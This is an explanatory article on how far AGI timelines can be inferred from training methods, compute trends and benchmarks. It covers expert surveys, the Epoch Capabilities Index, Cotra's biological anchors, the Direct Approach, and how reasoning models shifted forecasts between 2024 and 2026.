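# How far AGI timelines can be inferred from changes in training methods and benchmarks

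## What is being forecast, and how training and benchmarks enter the forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Nobody can directly measure how far away it is, so forecasters use indirect evidence, chiefly how developers train models and how those models score on standard tests, called benchmarks. Both training methods and benchmarks have changed since 2024. Developers once got most of their gains by training larger networks on more text, but they now also get them by rewarding models for solving problems and completing tasks. Benchmark designers have turned from exam questions towards long tasks and paid work, because the best models answer nearly all the older questions correctly. To infer a date for AGI from these changes, forecasters first have to decide which date they are forecasting, and then make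 several inferences to reach it.

### What a timeline states

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. People usually quote only its median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the odds are even. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The survey team fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average put a 50% chance on machines outperforming people at every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027, the date that might matter more to a government preparing for the worst.

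The forecast depended on how the question was worded. Some respondents gave a year for each fixed probability, and others gave a probability for each fixed year. The forecast reached 50% in 17 years with the first format and in 34 years with the second. Grace and colleagues do not know which format gives better forecasts, and weighted the two equally.

Some forecasters publish only the probability for a single date. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, for instance, puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, up from about 15%. Forecasts also depend on conditions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now gives dates that assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if the dates pass because governments slowed the companies down, that will not show the forecasts were wrong.

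### Several milestones under one name

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, has described it as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises that wording for leaving out physical tasks such as locomotion. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the standard as the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, measured with the test batteries that psychologists use on people. An overview by METR, which evaluates AI models, returns to a 1997 definition that required systems to be usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence.

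Another approach is to forecast when AI will automate AI research, which could speed up everything after it, rather than when AI will match people in general. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set a goal of a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and preferred defining that to satisfying everyone with a definition of AGI, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. The AI Futures Project makes separate forecasts for two milestones. The first is an Automated Coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. The second is what *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Using the same model of progress for both, the group expects top-expert-dominating AI one to three years after the Automated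 Coder, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026.

Grace and colleagues found a far wider gap. They asked some respondents when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others from the same pool when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The answers were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Grace and colleagues cannot explain the difference. Respondents may have pictured physical work for only one of the questions, thought about when companies would adopt the machines instead of when they would be feasible, or become more cautious after considering particular jobs such as surgeon and truck driver. Readers who see the experts' date without the question can misinterpret the forecast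 by about 70 years.

By September 2026, whether AGI was still in the future depended on how it was defined. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed it had reached AGI, but he left users to judge whether the model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). A month later, 80,000 Hours observed that AI still could not do most jobs. If that is right, Astra does not meet the definition in OpenAI's own charter, even if it is impressive by a looser one.

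### How developers make a current model

A model's training starts with pretraining, in which developers run a very large body of text and other data through a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers. The network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word), and the training procedure adjusts the numbers to make the actual next token more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the network learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. According to 80,000 Hours, developers have increased training computation more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of computation about three times as effective each year. Together, these gains increase effective compute roughly twelvefold a year.

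All later training counts as post-training. In one early form, people rate the model's answers, and developers train it to give the kind of answer the raters prefer. The form that upset many forecasts is reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. Developers give the model a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics puzzle, and the model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer. If the answer is right, the model is trained to be more likely to reason that way again. For years this hardly worked, because single steps were so unreliable that long chains almost never reached a correct answer, which left nothing to reward. It began to work well in 2024, when OpenAI used it to build o1 from the earlier GPT-4o. o1 scored 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of doctoral-level science questions on which GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing.

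Agentic training extends the method to tasks with many steps, in which the model uses tools such as a code editor or a browser. Small gains in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing such a task. Suppose a task has 20 steps, a single error ruins it, and errors are independent. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the task about 12% of the time (0.9^20). At 99% per step, it finishes about 82% of the time. A steady improvement in training can therefore look like a sudden new ability on a test of long tasks.

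Developers can also raise a score without further training by using more inference compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. When OpenAI let o1 run for up to 100 times longer than normal, its accuracy on coding problems kept rising. A benchmark result therefore depends on both the model and its inference compute, and a comparison between two models can mislead if one had far more time to answer.

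### Pretraining loss

The oldest measure of progress in training is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average is 0.77. A better model might give the same tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9, which lowers the average to 0.51. The average loss is also called log-perplexity because it is the natural logarithm of perplexity, the number of equally likely options that would leave the model just as unsure. In this example, perplexity falls from about 2.2 to about 1.7.

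Loss is useful to forecasters because it improves so regularly. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of the "scaling laws", loss falls roughly linearly as computation grows exponentially, down to a floor that no model can pass. It is much less clear what a given decline means for practical ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares loss to human reaction time, which correlates with intelligence but is not proportional to it. Developers measure loss on the pretrained model, so it does not reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

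### Benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It can distinguish between models only within a certain range of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, point out that OpenAI's first GPT model and the far more capable GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while two much later models, o1 and o3, would probably both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that designers have to trade range against precision, because questions of similar difficulty measure ability precisely over a narrow range, while questions of very different difficulty cover a wide range but give noisy results, with few questions at each level.

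A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score near the highest achievable mark, which can be below 100% because some questions have faulty answer keys. Saturation also happens fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, designed the hardest tier of FrontierMath to stay out of reach, but GPT-6 Astra saturated it in September 2026, just over a year after its release. Forecasters can mistake a flat score near the ceiling for stalled progress, and a flat score near zero gives them hardly any warning of later gains. The 80,000 Hours article predicted in August 2025 that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the benchmark was saturated three months before then.

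Even within a benchmark's working range, scores only rank models. A model that solves half of FrontierMath is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, as *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* puts it, but the percentages do not show how much better.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's answer to saturation is to join many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). By Epoch AI's *Overview*, it draws on 41 of them. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

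expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three sets of numbers together from the scores, without using release dates or training computation. Two models tested on different benchmarks can still receive comparable capability values if other models were tested on both, which links the benchmarks.

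An example from Epoch AI shows that the slope matters. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

The same ten-point gain in capability adds 20 percentage points on one benchmark and 47 on ARC-AGI, so someone watching only ARC-AGI would report a large jump.

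Ten points on the ECI do not translate directly into human terms. Epoch AI chose the units for convenience, setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and its *FAQ* warns that absolute values are meaningless by themselves. The spacing is also partly an assumption. Lewis argues that the S-shaped curve in the formula determines the size of each capability gap, and that other curves fit the scores about as well, though he concedes that the broad picture would be the same with a different curve. Nor does any ECI value represent human-level ability. Most humans score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance on expert science questions, whereas many models do the reverse. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* splits the index into four skills because a single number cannot rank humans above those models on one kind of test and below them on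 the other. The closest thing to a translation is an observed correspondence with METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded to about one doubling of that horizon.

### From a change in training to a date

Forecasts that start from training methods or benchmarks share a chain of four steps.

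1. A change in training alters a measured score.
2. The scores of successive models form a trend.
3. The forecaster extends the trend.
4. The forecaster equates some threshold on the trend with the milestone.

Ho and colleagues completed most of this chain of inference using the first version of the index, which had much larger units. The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, now 20 points, was less than one unit on that scale. Reinforcement learning had raised scores across many benchmarks, and the best models had improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Three more years at that rate would bring the score to about 4.4 in October 2028, which they converted into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. They called the forecast naive and did not extend it to a date for AGI. That would require assuming that an AI able to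 do 17-week tasks is AGI, or that it falls short by some known amount.

A benchmark score can rise without a matching rise in the ability people care about. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts François Chollet's 2019 argument that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can raise with enough training data without producing any general ability to reason. Companies may also aim their training at particular tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark, and worse on one that involves images, than their overall capability predicted. Reinforcement learning adds another bias, because it works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and benchmark designers favour the same tasks because a program can score them. Gains on the tests may therefore overstate gains in ordinary work. 80,000 Hours takes this concern seriously but reports some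 evidence against it. The o1 model improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training, and METR found similar rates of progress on the messier tasks in its collection.

Even if the scores are sound, the trend may be partly an artefact of the scale. Designers build new benchmarks to separate the current models, so the scale changes along with the models it measures. Apparent changes of slope need particular care. Ho and colleagues found that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.95 from April 2024, but when they ran their method on artificial data with no acceleration, they still found one 38% of the time on average. METR's time horizons show a similar acceleration in the same year, though Lewis suspects that both measures may share the same distortion.

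Extrapolating a trend assumes that its causes will continue. Ho and colleagues checked what a forecaster would have predicted in September 2024, just before reasoning models spread. The forecast would have only slightly underestimated the following year's progress, even though they chose that date as the worst case for their method. Over longer periods, the causes could change more. Reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training computation in 2024 and now uses most of it, according to an 80,000 Hours article, so it can no longer grow faster than the total. The same article predicts that limits on chip production will slow the total's growth, possibly to about 50% a year from 2029, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. AI that speeds up AI research would instead make progress faster than the trend.

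The threshold is the weakest part of the forecast, because the trend contains no information about where to put it. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project put the leading model at 161 on the ECI and current progress at 15 points a year. From the same data, a forecaster who thinks the milestone lies 30 points higher would expect it in two years, and one who thinks it lies 60 points higher would expect it in four. The group says it has the same difficulty with time horizons, because it does not know what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. It now gives most weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, because it is less uncertain about how much uplift the milestone would require.

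## Forecasts from training compute: the Biological Anchors report of 2020

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), the best-known forecast of the early 2020s, estimated how much computation it would take to train a powerful enough model and when a developer could afford that much, rather than extending a benchmark trend. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was forecasting transformative AI (TAI), which she defined as AI that makes the economy grow roughly 30% a year instead of 3%. An AI could meet the definition of AGI without having that effect, for instance if companies were slow to adopt it, so her dates are not strictly dates for AGI.

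### From the brain to a quantity of computation

Cotra counted computation in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. She put the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and guessed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because human designs still seemed cruder than evolved ones. With the usual proportions of a neural network, such a model would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Her formula for the cost of training it was:

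training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model does per second of experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of data points it needs. Cotra took K to be about 1,700 and α about 0.8, based on how the data needs of existing networks grew with their size. H is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds the model must act before its trainers can tell whether it did better or worse. H is about one second for predicting the next word, but it could be months for learning a new profession.

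With a horizon of nine hours, Cotra's central values give 10^16 × 32,000 × 6.5 × 10^14, or about 2 × 10^35 FLOP. She used wide ranges instead of single values, and her median for horizons of about this length was somewhat lower, at 3 × 10^34 FLOP.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. She thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution had selected animals for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training might need horizons just as long. But developers might find ways to use shorter ones. People could reward behaviour they expected to have good long-term results, or developers could train a model to reason in short steps and chain them together, which is close to what reasoning models later did.

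Cotra based her other anchors on a human lifetime, evolution and the genome. For the lifetime anchor, she took the roughly 10^24 FLOP that a human brain performs in 32 years and multiplied it by a thousand, partly because networks already needed far more data than a person sees in a lifetime. For the evolution anchor, she multiplied the computation in all animal nervous systems at any moment (10^25 FLOP per second) by the time since neurons appeared (10^16 seconds). The genome anchor assumed a network that performs about as many FLOP per second as the brain but has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million.

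| Anchor | Median training compute, 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon around 30 seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon around 9 hours | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon around 1 year | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor suggests | – | 10% |

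The weights are judgements, though Cotra used some evidence. She marked down the lifetime anchor because companies could already afford training runs near that size and had not produced anything transformative. (The median in the table includes this correction.) She doubted the genome anchor for a similar reason. If it were right, a model that learned unfamiliar video games as fast as a person should have cost only a few million dollars, and nobody had one. Under the assumptions behind her brain-sized networks, the same model would have cost about $200 million, which would explain why nobody had built it.

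### From computation to a date

The rest of the forecast depended on how quickly the compute requirement would fall and budgets would grow. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists Cotra's assumptions. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending would then double every 2.5 years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms would halve the required compute every 2 to 3.5 years.

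A simplified calculation shows how these give a date. It uses the 3 × 10^34 FLOP of the nine-hour horizon, ignores the ceiling on spending, and assumes that all three quantities double or halve every 2.5 years. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020. By 2025 it would buy four times as much, so $1 billion would pay for 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Better algorithms would have cut the requirement to a quarter, or 7.5 × 10^33 FLOP. That is about 19 million times what $1 billion would buy, and the gap shrinks by a factor of eight (2 × 2 × 2) every 2.5 years. Closing it takes eight such periods, or 20 years from 2025, which gives a date of 2045.

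The date moves to 2048 if the required compute is ten times larger and to 2042 if it is ten times smaller. A tenfold error in the 2025 budget also moves the date by 2.8 years. Even the lifetime and evolution anchors, which differ by a factor of ten trillion, give dates only 36 years apart. The date depends much more on the growth rates. If algorithms had cut the requirement threefold every year since 2020, with everything else unchanged, the date would be about 2033.

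Cotra's full model gave about a 46% chance that the necessary compute would be affordable by 2050, and her overall median was 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a widely read 2022 blog post, reported the model's output as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted that spending on the largest training run would double only every 8.4 years and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. According to Hadshar, using their figures in Cotra's model while keeping her anchors unchanged moved the median date to about 2090. The superforecasters also predicted that the largest run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, which was already too low in 2023.

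### The revision of 2022

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040. The main reason she gave in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* was that she now required less of the model. She had been picturing one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly develop the remaining capabilities. This also made short horizons more plausible, since programming offers plenty of data and quick feedback, and a coding model might speed up AI research without learning new skills as efficiently as a person.

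Her other reasons had more to do with evidence. She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, because she had used rental prices for an older chip, while large companies paid less and used better chips. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, though it might have stalled, and models had beaten forecasters' expectations on some benchmarks. She also expected profitable AI products to attract more investment in research than her simple trends allowed. The tenfold correction alone would move the date in the simplified example by less than three years, so much of the ten-year revision came from changes in what she was forecasting and how she thought developers would achieve it.

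The Chinchilla study of 2022, however, lengthened Cotra's timeline. It found that the ideal amount of training data grows in proportion to a model's number of parameters, P, where she had assumed the slower P^0.8. A brain-sized model would therefore need more data than she had thought. Chinchilla had also shown developers how to get a better model from the same compute, and it lengthened her timeline only because she had fixed the model's size by analogy with the brain. A reader replied that a brain cannot easily get more data, because the animal would have to live longer, so evolution may have made brains larger than an artificial network would need to be.

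### How the forecast has fared

In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argued that Cotra's original median looked about twenty years too late. The post relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI to check a later version of the model built by the researcher Tom Davidson. Davidson and Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Their estimates for spending and chip prices were nearly right, but efficiency improved threefold a year instead of by about 30%. With the observed rates, Davidson's model gives AGI in 2030.

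Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part she had studied least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for a transformative model, because researchers could not optimise directly for a task that nobody had yet solved. The original figure was already too low, and her adjustment moved it further in the wrong direction. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

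The same post argues that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, since keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. But a stable average can still be wrong, and nobody can check the required compute until someone builds the system. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* doubts that multiplying rough guesses works at all in such a case, and describes its author's failure to estimate the number of American car dealerships that way. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had objected that some new method would make the calculation irrelevant. As of early 2026, Astral Codex Ten had seen no such method.

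Supporters had always presented the method more modestly, as a way to find the range of plausible dates. Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends it on those grounds. Even by that standard, the model gave too little probability to early dates. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

### The Direct Approach

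In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI tried to replace the biological analogies with a measurement. They started from pretraining loss and asked how low it would have to fall before an expert could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's.

Loss never reaches zero, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The excess above the lowest possible loss measures how far the model's predictions are from the real pattern of human text, and determines how quickly a judge can tell the model's text from a human's. If the excess is 0.01 per token, each token of human text raises an ideal judge's log odds by 0.01 on average. A judge who starts undecided therefore needs about 460 tokens to reach odds of 100 to 1, since the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. If the excess falls to 0.001, the judge needs about 4,600. Real judges are worse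 than ideal ones, so Barnett and Besiroglu adjust for human skill. They then choose a length of text that seems long enough to represent serious work, find the loss at which a trained judge could not tell the two apart over that length, and use the scaling laws to estimate the compute needed to reach that loss.

If each tenfold increase in compute removes 30% of the excess loss, fooling the judge over texts ten times longer takes about three million times more compute. A forecaster who requires a convincing book instead of a convincing article therefore gets a very different forecast.

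The method assumes that the scaling laws hold far beyond the models on which researchers measured them. It also assumes that a model whose long texts pass for an expert's could do the expert's work, though a scientist's work also includes running experiments. A model can be competent without writing like a person, so *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, an essay explaining the approach, treats the result as an upper bound on the compute required. The essay puts a hard ceiling at about 10^40 FLOP and a central estimate between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, which overlaps the middle of Cotra's range.

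Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines the bound with growth in spending, hardware and efficiency to produce dates, and warns that the output is not its authors' overall view. It therefore relies on the growth rates that made Cotra's forecast wrong, and improves only the part of her forecast that mattered less.

### Compute after the turn to post-training

The Direct Approach treats training as one long pretraining run. Cotra allowed for reinforcement learning, but her method still gives a single total for all training. Developers now divide their computation between pretraining, reinforcement learning and the inference that users pay for. This division alone has little effect on the forecast date. In the simplified example, using half of the training budget for reinforcement learning halves the computation for pretraining and delays the date by ten months. It is harder to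 estimate how much pretraining a given amount of reinforcement learning is worth.

For pretraining, effective compute has a clear meaning. If a new model reaches some loss with 10^25 FLOP, and the old algorithms would have needed 3 × 10^25, the new ones are three times as efficient. A reasoning model may have no such multiplier, because the old method might not reach its score in competition mathematics at any scale. A multiplier based on mathematics would also differ from one based on translation. Forecasters can still express the gains from reinforcement learning as a single number, but that number depends on which tests they chose.

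Inference also affects how developers pretrain models. A model that reasons at length, both during reinforcement learning and for its users, has to be cheap to run. Developers therefore make it smaller and train it on much more data than would minimize loss for the compute, up to 100 times more according to Patel and Han (2026) in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. Someone who puts the whole training budget into a scaling law will predict a lower loss than the developer was aiming for.

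The Direct Approach still gives an upper bound after the change in training methods, because finding a way to reach competence with less compute does not increase the compute needed to imitate human writing. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at its work while making it less like a human writer, so the gap between the bound and the compute actually required may be growing.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale and data

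Cotra's calculation multiplies growth in compute by growth in efficiency, treating the two as independent. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that they are linked, because many improvements do little for small models and a lot for large ones. In an example with invented numbers, a design called mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and four times as efficient at 10^25. If a company discovers the design while training small models and measures the benefit after scaling up, part of the apparent improvement in algorithms is due to the increase in compute.

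Davidson examines a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster while the supply of chips hardly grows. The usual test is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by that of research effort, and a high enough ratio implies an explosion. Past efficiency gains came while compute was growing quickly, so they may overstate what researchers could achieve without more chips.

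The size of the overstatement depends on how companies measure efficiency. Suppose a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and the next with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and the older algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model. The apparent gain is a little over threefold. A fairer test would be to run the 2026 algorithms on the 2025 budget. If the older algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain is 2.5-fold. Davidson guesses that the real bias is about this small, because companies probably compare algorithms every few months, before compute has grown much. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question. The same bias affects ordinary timelines. If growth in compute slows around 2029, as 80,000 Hours expects, growth in measured efficiency should slow somewhat as well.

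Part of the gain comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, and Jerry Han took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Losses on different training texts are not comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, six years of improvements in data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of improvements in models made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent. The 2019 text consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up. By 2025, the collections drew on the whole web, and their makers used trained classifiers to pick out the text most likely to improve a model.

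Together, the two gains multiply to about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well short of the threefold a year in Epoch AI's data. Some of the difference may come from methods that companies keep secret, or from the easy benchmarks, but one would also expect it if many improvements help only at large scale. A training run of 10^19 FLOP uses about one thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

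Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little. Much of it kept very large training runs from breaking down, which let developers use more compute. A test at 10^19 FLOP cannot show that benefit. Careful data selection may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good.

If data does account for much of the gain at the largest scale, past efficiency growth is a less reliable guide to future growth, because developers can't keep getting the same gains from filtering the same web text. Text written by AI models might extend the supply, but Patel and Han did not test this. Automated researchers might also find better data faster, since much of that work consists of training models on different selections of text and comparing their scores.

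## Reasoning models: what the turn to reinforcement learning did to forecasts

Forecasts based on training compute assumed that developers would keep scaling up pretraining, and by late 2024 that assumption looked doubtful. According to Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, then only tenfold more for GPT-4.5, which it soon withdrew. Most leading models of 2024 were smaller than GPT-4. According to tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, GPT-4o and Claude 3.6 Sonnet were four to eight times smaller and performed as well or better, because researchers had found cheaper improvements in later stages of training. In January 2025, Caputo's *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* described growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall".

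### Three reversals of opinion

OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 and the full o1 that December. For o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI used about ten times more training compute and reasoning time. It found that performance improved steadily with more compute for reinforcement learning, much as it had with pretraining, which gave developers another kind of training to scale.

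AGI timelines shortened. 80,000 Hours collected statements from the time in a podcast episode recorded in January 2026. Sam Altman had said a year earlier, "We are now confident we know how to build AGI." Demis Hassabis thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected a "country of geniuses in a data centre" within two or three years. On Metaculus, a forecasting site, the predicted date for a strong form of AGI was July 2031.

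Forecasts of AGI moved later during the second half of 2025. By January 2026, the Metaculus date had moved to November 2033. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance that AI would be able to automate all AI research and development by the start of 2029, from 25% at the beginning of the year to 15% in August. 80,000 Hours gives two main reasons for the broader shift: gains in mathematics and programming had not spread to everyday tasks as people had hoped, and longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning both looked too expensive to keep scaling at the same rate.

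Forecasts reversed again within weeks. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, both much better at long programming tasks. 80,000 Hours added an update to its month-old explanation of why timelines had lengthened, saying that experts were shortening them again and that it suspected opinion had overshot in both directions. Redwood Research later put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, slightly above Greenblatt's figure from before the pessimism.

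### How rewarding correct answers raises scores

Reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards strengthens the reasoning behind correct answers, so a model can learn only from problems it sometimes solves. Suppose it attempts a problem 64 times. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one correct answer is 73% (1 − 0.98^64), so there is usually something to reward. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance, the chance of at least one correct answer is only 0.6%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. As the model masters the problems it sometimes solves, it begins to solve harder ones occasionally and can then learn from those.

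Longer reasoning helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token it writes, so it can do very little if it has to answer at once. Writing out its reasoning first gives it more computation and a record of its intermediate results, and lets it check a step or abandon a bad approach. Reinforcement learning rewards these behaviors when they lead to correct answers.

Drawing on Ord's analysis, 80,000 Hours attributes more than two-thirds of the improvement in reasoning models to the extra time they spend thinking. But extra time helps a model much more if it has learned to use it. AI researchers who disagreed with the 80,000 Hours episode pointed out that older models almost never completed software tasks that take a person more than about ten minutes, however long the models reasoned. If training and extra time each do little without the other, most of the gain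 could be attributed to either.

### GPT-4o and o3

The clearest evidence of how much a model can gain after pretraining comes from two OpenAI models with almost the same pretraining loss. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explained why loss alone is a poor basis for limits on AI development. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, gives these figures from his article:

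| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The capability scores come from an Anthropic index, the AECI, which is close but not identical to Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI scores GPT-4o at 128.8 and o3 at 147.1, a gap of 18 points rather than the AECI's 22.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year between 2022 and early 2026. The 0.002 difference between GPT-4o and o3 therefore equals about a month of ordinary pretraining progress. Models without reasoning training improved by about six points a year on Epoch AI's index, so at that rate even the smaller gap of 18 points would have taken three years.

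GPT-4.5 had by far the lowest loss of the four and still scored 12 points below o3. Someone forecasting from loss alone would have ranked it first and expected almost no difference among the other three. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits much of o3's gain to reinforcement learning. Its exact contribution is unclear because o3 also had more time to reason. According to the AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, OpenAI probably also fine-tuned its reasoning models on high-quality data.

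Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, goes further and concludes that, apart from GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. That broader claim is less secure because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and its published losses may not correct for the change. This should matter less for GPT-4o and o3, both of which came after the change.

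### The trend break of 2024

The same jump appears in the ECI frontier, the best score any model has reached by a given date. Epoch AI first reported that the frontier had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, at about 15 points a year compared with about 8. April 2024 was five months before the first reasoning model, so either the estimated date is imprecise or something else contributed. Scores from before 2023 are also very uncertain, and Ho and colleagues had already shown that their test often found an acceleration in artificial data that contained none.

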